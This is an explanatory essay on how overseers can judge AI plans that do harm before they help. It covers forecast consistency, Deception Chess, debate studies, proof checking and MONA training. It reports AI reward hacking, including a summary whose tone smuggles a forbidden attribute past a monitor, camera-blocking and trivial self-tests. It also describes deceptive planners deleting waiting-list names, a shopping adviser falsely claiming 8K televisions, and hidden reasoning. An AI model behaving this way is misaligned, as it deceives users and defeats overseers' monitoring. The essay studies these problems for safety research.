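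The two data sets can't show whether a route is missing, because neither contains both the treatment and the outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that if the outcome can take any value and nothing limits the effect through missing routes, the early measurements are compatible with any long-run effect. But if the overseer had good reason to think that the merger could cause at most 15 deaths by other routes, they could conclude that it would still save at least five lives overall.

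### Forecasts that contradict one another

An overseer can check some distant forecasts against one another long before their outcomes are known. Suppose the planner gives these probabilities:

- 70 percent that the service will treat 1,200 patients a week by the end of the year
- 60 percent that the nurses will transfer
- 80 percent that it will reach 1,200 if they do
- 20 percent that it will reach 1,200 if they do not

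The last three imply a 56 percent chance of reaching 1,200 (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), so at least one of the four figures is wrong.

Forecasts over different periods also have to be consistent with each other. If an event has a constant probability f in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A risk of 1 percent a year is therefore about 63 percent over a century. People who add the yearly risks overestimate it at 100 percent, and people who average them underestimate it at 1 percent.

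Tetlock and colleagues used this formula to work out what each forecaster's five-year probabilities implied for 10 and 25 years. The forecasters' actual answers differed from the implied ones by 8 percentage points on average. The nuclear specialists, who were also more accurate, came closest. This suggests consistency and accuracy go together, but the study was small, and a forecaster who expects a risk to change has good reason to depart from the formula.

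Strong AI systems can contradict themselves too. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models With Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found that a chess program gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. They also found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, forecast that sporting records would get worse in some years, although a record can only improve. Such obvious errors are probably rarer now. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, writes that these systems have learned that probabilities must add up to 100 percent.

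A forecast can pass the check and still be false. The planner could make its four figures agree by raising the chance that the nurses will transfer from 60 to 83 percent, whatever the nurses intend to do. But the higher figure is a stronger claim, which the overseer could test in week six.

### Competence without good aims

The main objection to all these checks is that accurate predictions show only competence. A capable system with bad aims, such as the planner rewarded for short waiting lists, would predict its early steps as well as one with good aims.

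Suppose 60 of 100 plans are farsighted, 30 come from systems with a wrong picture of the world, and 10 come from systems that have a wrong aim or are deceptive. Each prediction has a 30 percent chance of coming true if the system has a wrong picture of the world and a 90 percent chance otherwise. The table assumes that the predictions are independent.

| Predictions, all correct | Farsighted | Wrong picture | Wrong aim or deception |
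|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 84% | 2% | 14% |
| 10 | 86% | under 0.1% | 14% |

The first three predictions together raise the overseer's confidence by 24 percentage points, and the next seven together raise it by about one point. However long the record, confidence can't exceed 60 in 70, or about 86 percent. Under the earlier decision rule, that justifies continuing only if the loss from a malfunction is less than six times the benefit of a good plan.

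The checks do remove most of the honest mistakes. In the example, systems with a wrong aim or an intention to deceive make up a quarter of the malfunctions at the start, but nine tenths of those left after three correct predictions. After three correct predictions, an overseer should therefore look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for a fourth. The objection will also matter more as AI forecasting improves, because fewer malfunctions will come from a wrong picture of the world and more of the rest will pass the checks.

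A system that carries out its own plan can also make its predictions come true. If it has forecast that the waiting list will shrink by a third, it can delete names to meet the forecast. The overseer therefore needs measurements that the system does not control. The overseer should also be wary of training the system on its prediction scores, because this could teach it to manipulate outcomes more often.

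Predictions can still reveal a wrong aim if the overseer asks about the right outcomes. The overseer could ask the planner what will have happened, six months from now, to the patients who leave the waiting list. A planner that has a wrong aim but answers honestly will forecast that many of them will still be untreated, and the overseer can reject the plan before it starts. The planner's competence helps here, because a more accurate forecast exposes the problem more clearly. A deceptive planner might claim that nearly all of them will have been treated, but a later survey of those patients would show that this was false.

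Such questions make deception harder, but only to the extent that the overseer thinks of the right ones. If the worst harm would come years after approval, early scores can't show whether the system's forecast about it was honest, so the overseer has to rely on the system's stated reasons.

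## Chess advisers who may be lying, and what explanations prove

A deceptive system can explain a plan as easily as an honest system can. An overseer who has to rely on such explanations needs to know how often people can tell a good one from a false one when the adviser knows the subject better than they do.

Chess offers a small version of this problem. A sacrifice gives up a piece for an advantage several moves later, so a brilliant sacrifice and a blunder can begin with the same loss. Strong players can often tell them apart when weak ones can't. Ratings measure the gap in skill, and a computer can show afterwards who was right.

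*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed training two kinds of chess program, one that tries to help a player win and one that tries to make the player lose. The player would get one of them at random. The hostile program would have to give sound advice for much of the game, or the player would stop following it, but each good move would also improve the player's position. The best move can look very strange to people, so the friendly program might have to recommend moves that look strong as well as being strong. The hostile program could copy any of the friendly program's output.

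Miller and colleagues also describe when a player should follow advice blindly. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors and the adviser knows which one. A player who guesses wins 10 percent of the time. If the adviser has a 20 percent chance of being honest, a player who follows the advice wins 20 percent of the time, even though the adviser is probably lying. Chess players who are about to lose can also follow doubtful advice because they have almost nothing left to lose, but most overseers have more at stake.

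### Two games of Deception Chess

In October 2023, a user of the online forum LessWrong who writes as Zane proposed playing such games with human advisers, following a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Deception Chess, a weak player faces a stronger opponent and gets advice from three people who are stronger than both. One adviser is honest, and the other two secretly want the player to lose.

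*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which Zane was the honest adviser. The player was rated roughly 850 on the US scale, the opponent (the program Komodo 12) about 1,250, and the advisers about 1,550. Under the standard rating formula, the player alone would score about 9 percent against such an opponent and an adviser would score about 85 percent, counting a draw as half a win. The player and advisers discussed the moves in an online chat for two and a half hours.

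The liars began with good advice to avoid exposing themselves. On move 17, one suggested a bad pawn move. Zane had considered two replies but missed a third, which the program played. On move 21, Zane wanted to bring the queen forward. A liar warned that the program could trap it there and that Zane was probably plotting. The player believed the liar and made a quieter move, which turned out to be the best available.

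On move 30, Zane recommended sacrificing a pawn to reach a simpler position, which Zane thought was winning. Everyone else found the sacrifice suspicious, and the player chose another move. This advice most resembled a farsighted plan, and the group rejected it because of its early harm.

The player still won, helped by several simple mistakes from Komodo, but afterwards thought one of the liars was 70 percent likely to be the honest adviser. The other liar had kept recommending a king move that everybody disliked, reasoning that an honest adviser would not back down just because possible liars objected. Persistence despite criticism is therefore little evidence of honesty.

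The second game had a wider gap in skill. The player was a beginner, the advisers were rated about 1,900 on the website Chess.com, and the opponent, Komodo 10, was officially rated 1,400 there. On move 17, the honest adviser urged the player to trade queens, but the player followed the liars. On move 22, a liar suggested using a knight to capture a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but time was short and the player quickly took the rook. Komodo then took the player's queen and checkmated the player on move 34.

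That capture was the reverse of a J-curve, with an early gain followed by a much larger loss. An overseer who worries only about plans that begin badly would have approved it.

Afterwards, the second player was sure that the adviser who had suggested the capture had been lying, though perhaps only in hindsight. The first player won while trusting a liar, and the second lost because of a liar's advice despite eventually suspecting the right person, so winning or losing is a poor measure of whether a player could tell who was honest.

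### What two games can show

Zane never organised a third game, and two games are far too few to estimate how often liars succeed. The participants were volunteers whose skill levels did not match the plan well. In the first game, Zane could not find an opponent that would reliably beat the player and lose to the advisers.

The beginner in the second game was also unsure of chess notation, and on move 15 moved a different pawn from the one the advisers suggested. Some readers thought this spoiled the test. Another replied that real overseers will be confused too, and that a good adviser should prevent such slips. That is a fair point about whether advice helps, but a misread move is no evidence of whether people can detect lies.

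A more serious limitation is that the players could judge advice by its results. The effects of a bad chess move often appear within a few turns, so a player can learn whom to trust before the game is over. An overseer can't judge a plan this way when its benefit isn't due until next year.

Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, came closer to that situation by asking readers to judge a single move. Willis wrote the arguments for two imaginary AI systems, one truthful and one deceptive. In the first position, three readers, one of them rated 2,100, all chose the weaker move, though the difference in strength was small. One reader had at first favoured the better move, but the truthful side defended it with a sequence too long to follow, and the reader began to suspect a trick and switched.

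In the second position, readers could question both sides. One reader asked several rounds of questions and bluffed about ignoring both recommendations to see how each side would react. The reader became 75 percent confident in the deceptive side and played its move. That left the reader behind by the equivalent of about two pawns, when the right move would have put the reader ahead by about two.

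The deceptive side argued that its move would win material, and the reader could see that it would. But even after consulting a computer, the reader could not see why the opponent would still be winning. The questions had focused on a different reply, so the truthful side never had a chance to explain the problem.

### AI systems that argue before a judge

Researchers have since run much larger experiments in which AI systems do the arguing. In a debate, two systems defend opposing answers, and a judge who knows less decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than people, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single system argue for one answer, which may be wrong. The doctors who saw explanations of sepsis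 treatment were in a similar position, because nobody argued against the AI's recommendation.

The early results were mixed, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. When judges had the same information as the debaters, they did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly.

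The advantage in the hidden-text experiments could have come from debaters quoting useful passages. Quoting would help an overseer who lacks information, but not one who has all the available facts and still can't tell where a plan leads.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how well people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percent compared with their earlier answers, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 percent. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 percent among people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 but only 4.7 percent among sceptics, who probably had more mistaken beliefs to correct.

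Carro and colleagues ran a similar test with 507 people and ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements, taking three turns each of at most 100 words. The table compares the judges' answers before and after the debate. The instructions for the AI judges in the table planted no false beliefs.

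| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Group of people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Chance could explain the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 but probably not the three improvements. People who heard from a single adviser did no better than before, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

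Debate clearly corrected some false beliefs, but individual judges were still right only 57.6 percent of the time, not far above the 50 percent expected from a coin toss. The percentages imply that about 90 people judged alone, which gives a margin of error of about ten points. If judges err equally often in both directions, their verdicts have a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. A favourable verdict would then raise a plan's chance of being farsighted from 10 percent to only 13 percent.

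Confident judges were more reliable. Among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate, 74 percent were right, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. That would raise the same plan's chance to 24 percent, but it is still weaker evidence than the check in the first worked example, which had a ratio of 4.

### When a critic helps

An overseer can let a critic agree or disagree with a plan instead of requiring one system to defend it and another to attack it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI system proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic was free to agree or disagree. A weaker AI judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect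 answers.

Compared with consultancy, the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models tested with the main instructions, and made no clear difference in the other two. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, without rejecting noticeably more right ones. Further rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing, so a single independent critique may be enough.

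The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairs without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked the solution much less often once they had the critic's assessment. They treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, an overseer could check whether it spots wrong answers better than the judge does and whether the judge tests its objections.

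A judge can check an objection to a computer program by trying the input that supposedly breaks it. Some objections to a plan with early harm are almost as easy to check. If a critic says the nurses won't move to the health service's merged clinic, the overseer can ask them. But the overseer can't find out in time whether a critic is right that patients will stop coming in the second year.

Early harm also gives the critic an easy argument. The critic can truthfully say that the service will treat fewer patients next month, while the proposer can only predict that the number will recover. Judges may therefore reject farsighted plans, as the players in the first chess game rejected Zane's sacrifice. None of these debate experiments tested whether judges do this, because their questions had settled answers.

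### Whether checking a plan is easier than making one

In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky argues that no amount of inspection would let people determine whether a very capable AI's output will have good consequences. He reasons that the AI considers options people have not thought of and acts in a world that nobody fully understands. If people could foresee every effect of its plan, he adds, the AI would be much weaker than they are in that field.

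He compares such a plan to an air conditioner design shown to someone in the thirteenth century. That person could read the design correctly and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they don't know.

Yudkowsky is right that reading a plan with early harm is not enough to show that it will work. An overseer could study the clinic merger for months without learning whether the service will treat 1,200 patients a week by December. But the same is true of human plans. Nobody could have established by reading the protocol that bypass surgery would save more lives than it took. An overseer needs only enough confidence to pass the threshold in the earlier decision rule, which for many plans is well below certainty. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for the plans he had in mind, on which everyone's survival depends, because the loss from a bad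 plan would be enormous and nobody could try again.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped write the 2018 debate proposal, replied that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. People can recognise a good scientific paper they could not have written, or test a computer chip they could not have designed. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the simpler example of a Sudoku puzzle, which may take a long time to solve but almost no time to check.

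These examples do not carry over easily to plans with early harm. A buyer can test a finished chip by running it, and a completed Sudoku contains everything needed to check it, but the important part of the clinic plan is a benefit that does not exist yet.

Christiano's better argument for this case is that once somebody points to a real security flaw in a program, others can usually confirm it quickly, and AI systems could do much of the searching. He accepts that it is hard to show that a program has no flaw, since an attacker can hide one in a single place while the defender has to search everywhere. The second chess game partly supports him. The honest adviser correctly warned about the rook, and the player could have checked this by looking one move ahead, but was in too much of a hurry. But in Willis's second position, the flaw was too deep for the reader to understand even afterwards.

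Finding a fatal flaw is stronger evidence against a plan than finding none is in its favor. Suppose critics find a fatal, checkable flaw in 60 percent of malfunctions and never in a farsighted plan. If they find one, the overseer can reject the plan with certainty. If they find none, that result is 2.5 times as likely for a farsighted plan as for a malfunction (100 percent versus 40 percent), so an even chance that the plan is farsighted rises to only 71 percent. A deceptive system would choose flaws that critics tend to miss, so the true figure could be lower.

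John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, objects in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that people often don't know what to check. He says if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find an avoidable flaw he hadn't noticed when he bought it. Manufacturers have little reason to fix defects that buyers overlook. He expects the same problem when people delegate difficult work to AI.

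His objection applies to the clinic merger, where an overseer who watched only patient numbers would miss deaths caused by longer ambulance journeys from the outlying towns. Early harm could make this worse, because the overseer might spend the first months worrying about a fall in patient numbers that the planner had predicted.

However, the household goods Wentworth describes are still useful. A refrigerator with a hidden defect keeps food cold, and the buyer could not have built a better one. An overseer can likewise approve an imperfect plan if it is better than doing nothing. That is less reassuring when a system has deliberately hidden the defect, because it may have chosen one that does more harm than the plan does good. Wentworth thinks delegating most AI safety research to AI has a real chance of succeeding, though he does not expect it to usually work.

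Part of this dispute is over whether checking a plan takes less effort than making one, but the answer wouldn't settle the overseer's decision. A check could take a hundredth of the effort of making the plan and still miss half of all malfunctions. The overseer needs to know how often a check passes bad plans and rejects good ones, and everyday examples from either side can't establish those rates for AI plans that do harm early.

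### Proofs and plans

People can already rely on mathematical arguments that they could not have found and may not find intuitive. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

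A proof checker is a program that accepts each step of a proof only if it follows from earlier steps, definitions or axioms by fixed rules. If a proof passes, the theorem is true, even if a deceptive system wrote the proof and nobody finds it intuitive. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, but it is usually far shorter than the proof. Human checking of proofs is less dependable. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for 11 years before somebody found the error.

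The health-service planner could also supply a proof that the merged clinic can treat 1,200 patients a week, assuming that 20 nurses transfer and each can treat 60. The reasoning is valid, but the nurses may resign instead. A checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but overseers need outside evidence to tell whether the assumptions are true.

A proof can rest on a wrong aim in the same way. Wentworth imagines an AI that gives him a mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator is best for him by his own long-term values. He could not verify the proof, because he does not understand those values well enough to know whether it describes them correctly.

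A formal argument can still help by listing what a plan depends on. The clinic proof would list the number of nurses and how many patients each can treat, and the overseer could check both. But the list includes only the assumptions needed for the claim the system chose to prove. A proof about patient numbers needs no assumption about ambulance journeys, so it would not reveal that people in the outlying towns were in danger.

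An overseer who takes a system's word for such facts also needs to know whether its stated reasons are its real ones. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) gives evidence that a model's written reasoning can leave out what drives its actions. Hill and Blair (2025) also warn, in *Alien Oracles*, that an AI system could give a military commander a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its recommendation.

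General Ulysses Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg, in the American Civil War, is an example of a plan that looked reckless. Grant cut his army off from its supply lines to attack the city from behind. His subordinate William Sherman expected a disaster but followed orders, and Vicksburg fell. Sherman knew and trusted Grant, whereas an overseer may have no comparable experience of a new AI system.

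Hill and Blair suggest asking several independently developed AI systems to analyse the same problem. A commander could act on a plan when the systems agree and investigate when they do not, just as artillery crews fire only when separate calculations agree.

Carro and colleagues' tests of AI judges show why judges should be independent of one another. The researchers told about half of the judges to hold false beliefs. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. When panels of seven judges from different models discussed their answers without having to agree, accuracy rose from 58 to 64 percent. Systems from different companies may still share training data and mistakes, and Yudkowsky warns that very capable systems could cooperate against the people using them.

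Requiring agreement could also block farsighted plans that only the most capable system can recognise. Weaker Go programs might have voted against AlphaGo's move 37. Under Hill and Blair's proposal, such a disagreement would go to a human, who would have to judge the plan from the competing explanations.

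## Training an AI to propose only plans its overseers endorse in advance

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). It rewards each step an AI system takes for its immediate result and for how useful the overseer expects it to be, but not for its later results. This does little to reinforce plans that overseers cannot follow, so they should less often have to decide whether such a plan is farsighted or a malfunction.

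### What the training rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which the AI Clinician's developers used, favours the action with the highest expected total reward:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, can give later rewards less weight. MONA replaces all the later rewards with a single number, the overseer's approval A:

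r₀ + A

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later on, made before anyone has seen the results.

Suppose the health-service planner can either merge its clinics or extend their evening hours. Merging scores −2 in the first month and +9 after that, for a total of 7 (with γ at 1). Extending hours scores +1 and then +2, for a total of 3. Ordinary training favours the merger whether the +9 comes from treating more patients or from patients giving up and leaving the waiting list.

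Under MONA, the result depends on what the overseer foresees. An overseer who understands how one large clinic could treat more people might give the merger an approval of 8 and longer hours an approval of 2. The merger would then win by 6 to 3, so MONA does not rule out a J-curve if the overseer foresees the recovery. If the overseer saw no way for the merger to help, they would give it 0 and it would lose. Training would then not reinforce a merger whose only benefit was a misleadingly short waiting list, even if nobody discovered the trick.

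Farquhar and colleagues define a system as having an incentive to control something if controlling it could raise the total that training maximises. They prove that ordinary training creates this incentive for every later state of the world and every later reward, while MONA limits it to the immediate result of the current action, the immediate reward and the approval. A planner trained with MONA therefore gains nothing by closing a clinic now to distort next year's waiting list, but it could still gain by describing the merger misleadingly to win approval.

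The theorem concerns what training rewards, and a trained system may still do something else. It could have picked up harmful aims from another part of its training, or it could stumble on a long-range trick whose first step happened to earn approval. Farquhar and colleagues accept both possibilities, though they think a system is much less likely to find a damaging plan by accident than by searching for one.

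### Three experiments

MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, none of which would earn the undeserved reward alone. Farquhar and colleagues built three tasks where such hacking was possible. In each, they compared MONA with ordinary training that used the same reward signals but let later rewards influence earlier steps.

In the first task, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed.

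After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on tests it had not written. The model trained with MONA did better on those tests but earned less measured reward, so comparing the two by measured reward would have favored the model that wrote worse programs.

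In the second task, the model had to decide on invented loan applications without using a forbidden attribute of the applicant. It first summarised each application, and a monitor penalised any reference to the attribute in the summary. The model then made its decision from the summary alone. By design, the attribute predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 percent of the time. A model that relied on the finances could score at most 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1.

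Ordinary training produced a model that scored higher than that. It had learned to pass on the forbidden attribute through the tone of its summaries, and the monitor did not detect this. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4. When the researchers changed only the attribute in the application, the MONA model's performance hardly changed, while the other model's fell sharply.

The third task was a computer game on a four-by-four grid. The player was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Each box earned a point, so a player that blocked the camera with one box could push in both and score twice. Players that planned many steps ahead learned to do this, and players trained with MONA did not. Training with MONA also removed the habit from a player that the researchers had deliberately started off blocking the camera.

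The researchers also varied the quality of the approval in the grid game. With accurate forecasts, a player that looked only one step ahead did well. When they added random errors to the forecasts, the player had to look further ahead to finish the task reliably, which brought it closer to discovering the trick. The researchers could safely allow a longer horizon when blocking the camera took three boxes instead of one. A developer of a real system would not know how many steps the simplest trick required.

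The first two experiments had only two steps each, and the approval came from an AI model that rated one narrow feature of the first step. Neither tested whether a human overseer can forecast the value of a long plan. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded references to the forbidden attribute instead of penalising them, and the results were much the same. So the benefit in that task came mainly from cutting the link to later rewards, and the AI model's ratings contributed little.

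The researchers also ran a fourth task, in which two AI systems bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the bidders to take turns winning at very low prices. The bidders tried this but always went back to competing, so there was no stable hack for MONA to prevent.

MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. The programming model could have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, without having planned anything when it wrote the tests. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate, and to use other methods against hacks within a step.

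### An overseer that has to be learned

In the grid game, the researchers could calculate the approval exactly because they knew the best way to play. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this perfect overseer with one that learned from examples. Two simple statistical models estimated the chance that a move belonged to the intended behaviour and the chance that it belonged to the camera trick. The approval was the first estimate minus the second.

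| Training | Intended behaviour | Camera trick |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA, exact approval | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| MONA, learned approval (best run) | 11.9% | 0.0% |

The first two rows come from data that Google DeepMind released, which Heath checked without repeating the full training. The last row is new. Its 0.0 percent is much less encouraging than it looks, because the player presumably failed to do anything useful in the remaining 88 percent of cases, and a player that can't finish the task has little chance to cheat at it.

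Heath makes the same point and also cautions that the run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and that most settings were tried only once. With more training, the player might have learned the task or rediscovered the trick. MONA has therefore worked well in a toy game with a perfect overseer, but nobody yet knows how well it works in that game with an imperfect overseer and enough training.

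### Milestones that become targets

An overseer who struggles to forecast a plan's value might prefer to simulate the plan and base the approval on the result. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. After the model wrote a summary, a separate copy of the model that was no longer being trained made the decision, and they used that decision's score as the approval for the summary.

The reward hacking returned, and the model learned to write summaries whose tone led the other copy to use the forbidden attribute. The model still looked only one step ahead, but the approval now depended on the outcome, so it could earn approval by influencing the outcome in a way the designers had not wanted. This could happen without the overseer carrying out the plan, because a simulated outcome was enough.

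An overseer who reviews an existing plan in stages can get good evidence from milestones, meaning intermediate results promised by certain dates. But if the developers also reward the system for reaching its milestones, they train it to reach them by any available means, as with the planner rewarded for short waiting lists.

Milestones can influence training even if the developers never use them as a reward. Suppose the developers have 20 candidate planners, of which ten are honest and ten can fake a milestone. Five of the honest ones miss the milestone through bad luck, and the developers discard every planner that missed. The share of honest planners falls from 50 percent to 33 percent.

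Corrections made long afterwards carry a similar risk. If developers discover months later that a system tampered with its measurements, training it not to do so again favours systems whose tampering nobody finds as much as systems that do not tamper. An overseer can reduce the danger by keeping some measurements out of training and model selection, and using them only to decide whether to continue a plan.

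Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing the approval, starting with the safest:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves steps that would help them do so.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the AI system carries on.
3. The overseer hands the prediction to somebody better at it, such as a research team or a prediction market.
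4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulation and uses the result.
5. The AI system finishes the task in a simulation, and the overseer uses the result.
6. The overseer waits for the real outcome and uses that, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

They expect the second method to often be the right one, because people can often judge a plan that they could not have devised or carried out. The third has an easily overlooked risk. Traders in a prediction market might notice that a loan summary contained the forbidden attribute, correctly predict a high score, and not explain why. The overseer would then unknowingly approve the hack. An overseer who delegates the forecast should therefore ask whether the plan will do what people want, not just whether it will score well.

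### Judging advice after its simulated consequences

Other researchers recommend nearly the opposite. Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings of the systems' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that a person who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice can influence that guess. Training may then favour advice that creates false hopes.

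An alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has a model predict what the user would do after receiving the advice and what would follow. The evaluator sees this prediction before rating the advice. The prediction may be wrong, but the model that makes it does not see the conversation, so the adviser cannot improve its rating by making the evaluator more optimistic about the outcome.

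Liang and colleagues tested this on systems that advised people about products, restaurants and online courses. Each adviser could see the features of three options, but the user could not. During training, another AI model played the user and the evaluator. As advisers trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the real value of their advice fell. One adviser trained this way told a shopper who wanted a television with 8K resolution that two of the models had it. None did, and the adviser trained with hindsight said so.

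They then had 200 people shop with the help of one of two advisers. The true value of a purchase was −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best deal scored 1. Buying nothing scored 0.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after the advice (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
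| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Just after the conversation, the shoppers rated the two advisers almost equally, so their first impressions were very little evidence of which adviser was misleading them. The ratings diverged only once the shoppers knew what they had bought.

Farquhar and colleagues discuss this work and describe such misleading advice as a one-step hack, which MONA was not meant to prevent. They prefer to keep approval independent of outcomes and address these hacks in other ways, such as by helping people evaluate an AI's output. Debate is one candidate method, though its record is mixed.

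The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different faults. In the shopping experiment, the outcome was a good measure of what people wanted, because the adviser could not change whether a television had 8K resolution. In the loan experiment, it was a bad measure, because the forbidden attribute raised the score. Showing an evaluator the consequences helps when they are the right ones to judge by, but otherwise it gives the system a more direct way to exploit them.

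Simulated hindsight could help people judge plans that do harm early. A person asked about the clinic merger in its second month would probably rate it badly, while a person who had seen a simulated year could take the recovery into account. But the simulation would have to predict correctly how the plan would affect nurses, patients and ambulances over twelve months. A planner trained on the results could learn to propose whatever the simulation was too optimistic about. Liang and colleagues tested single decisions with quick, checkable results, and they acknowledge that long processes with many stages may need a different kind of simulation.

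In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (November 2026), Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues extend the criticism of immediate ratings to months and years of use. They argue that training on short-term satisfaction ignores how AI systems affect people's skills, relationships, emotions and sense of control over their lives. They cite a year-long study in which AI first made cancer specialists more productive, then gradually eroded their expertise. The rook capture in the second chess game likewise brought a gain first and harm later.

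Their paper reviews earlier research and includes no training experiment. It gives reasons to think immediate ratings miss real harm, but no evidence that training on long-term outcomes would prevent it. Denton and colleagues describe a discouraging precedent. Companies that recommend videos and articles moved from counting clicks to measuring long-term value, but usually measured it by whether people kept coming back, which can reward addiction. Long-term effects are also hard to trace to a particular feature of an AI system, because so much else happens in a user's life over a year.

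Denton and colleagues use "myopia" differently from MONA, so their paper is not a direct reply to it. They object to evaluators who consider only the present. MONA relies on evaluators who look far ahead, and restricts only which rewards can shape the system's behaviour. An overseer who foresaw the erosion of doctors' skills could account for it in a MONA approval, but would also have to decide whether to override a doctor who prefers the convenient tool. Denton and colleagues warn that overriding people's preferences raises a question of paternalism, since people disagree about what is good for them.

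### What the restriction costs

MONA removes good plans along with bad ones when overseers cannot follow either. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA. A Go expert asked to forecast the move's value would probably have rated it low, so the training would have discouraged it.

The paper also proves two results about how much performance MONA gives up. If approval were perfect, a system trained with MONA would choose as well as the best possible player. If approval were based on how well an expert would do from the resulting position, the system would do at least as well as the expert. It could do better because it can compare every available move, while the expert only has to judge positions. The loss in performance therefore depends on how far the overseers' foresight falls short of what the system could have found without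 them.

Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on the same quantities as a decision about a single plan. Suppose ordinary training would lead a system to 100 plans that nobody can understand. If 85 are farsighted and gain 10 each, while 15 are malfunctions and lose 90 each, together they lose 500, and the overseer is better off without them. If each malfunction loses only 30, the plans gain 400 overall, and using MONA forgoes that gain. Excluding the whole group would give up more if the overseer could identify even some of the malfunctions and reject only those.

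Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, except where even a few disguised failures would be intolerable. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking before it did serious harm, and that MONA would become necessary once they no longer could. Their advice depended on how weak those systems were, and developers should not assume it holds for the much more capable systems of late 2026.

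### Whether rivals would win

An overseer also has to consider competitors who don't accept this restriction. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, raised this problem in the comments on Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Christiano described the assumption that, for any strategy an AI with bad aims could use to gain long-term influence, a group of people with similar resources could use a comparable one. If so, people with well-behaved AI systems would keep their share of influence over the future.

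Dai replied that an AI which respects its users' short-term preferences will also respect their mistakes. It would do worse than one that understood and planned for what the users ultimately wanted, and hostile systems could exploit those mistakes. People also can't copy a strategy they are unable to understand.

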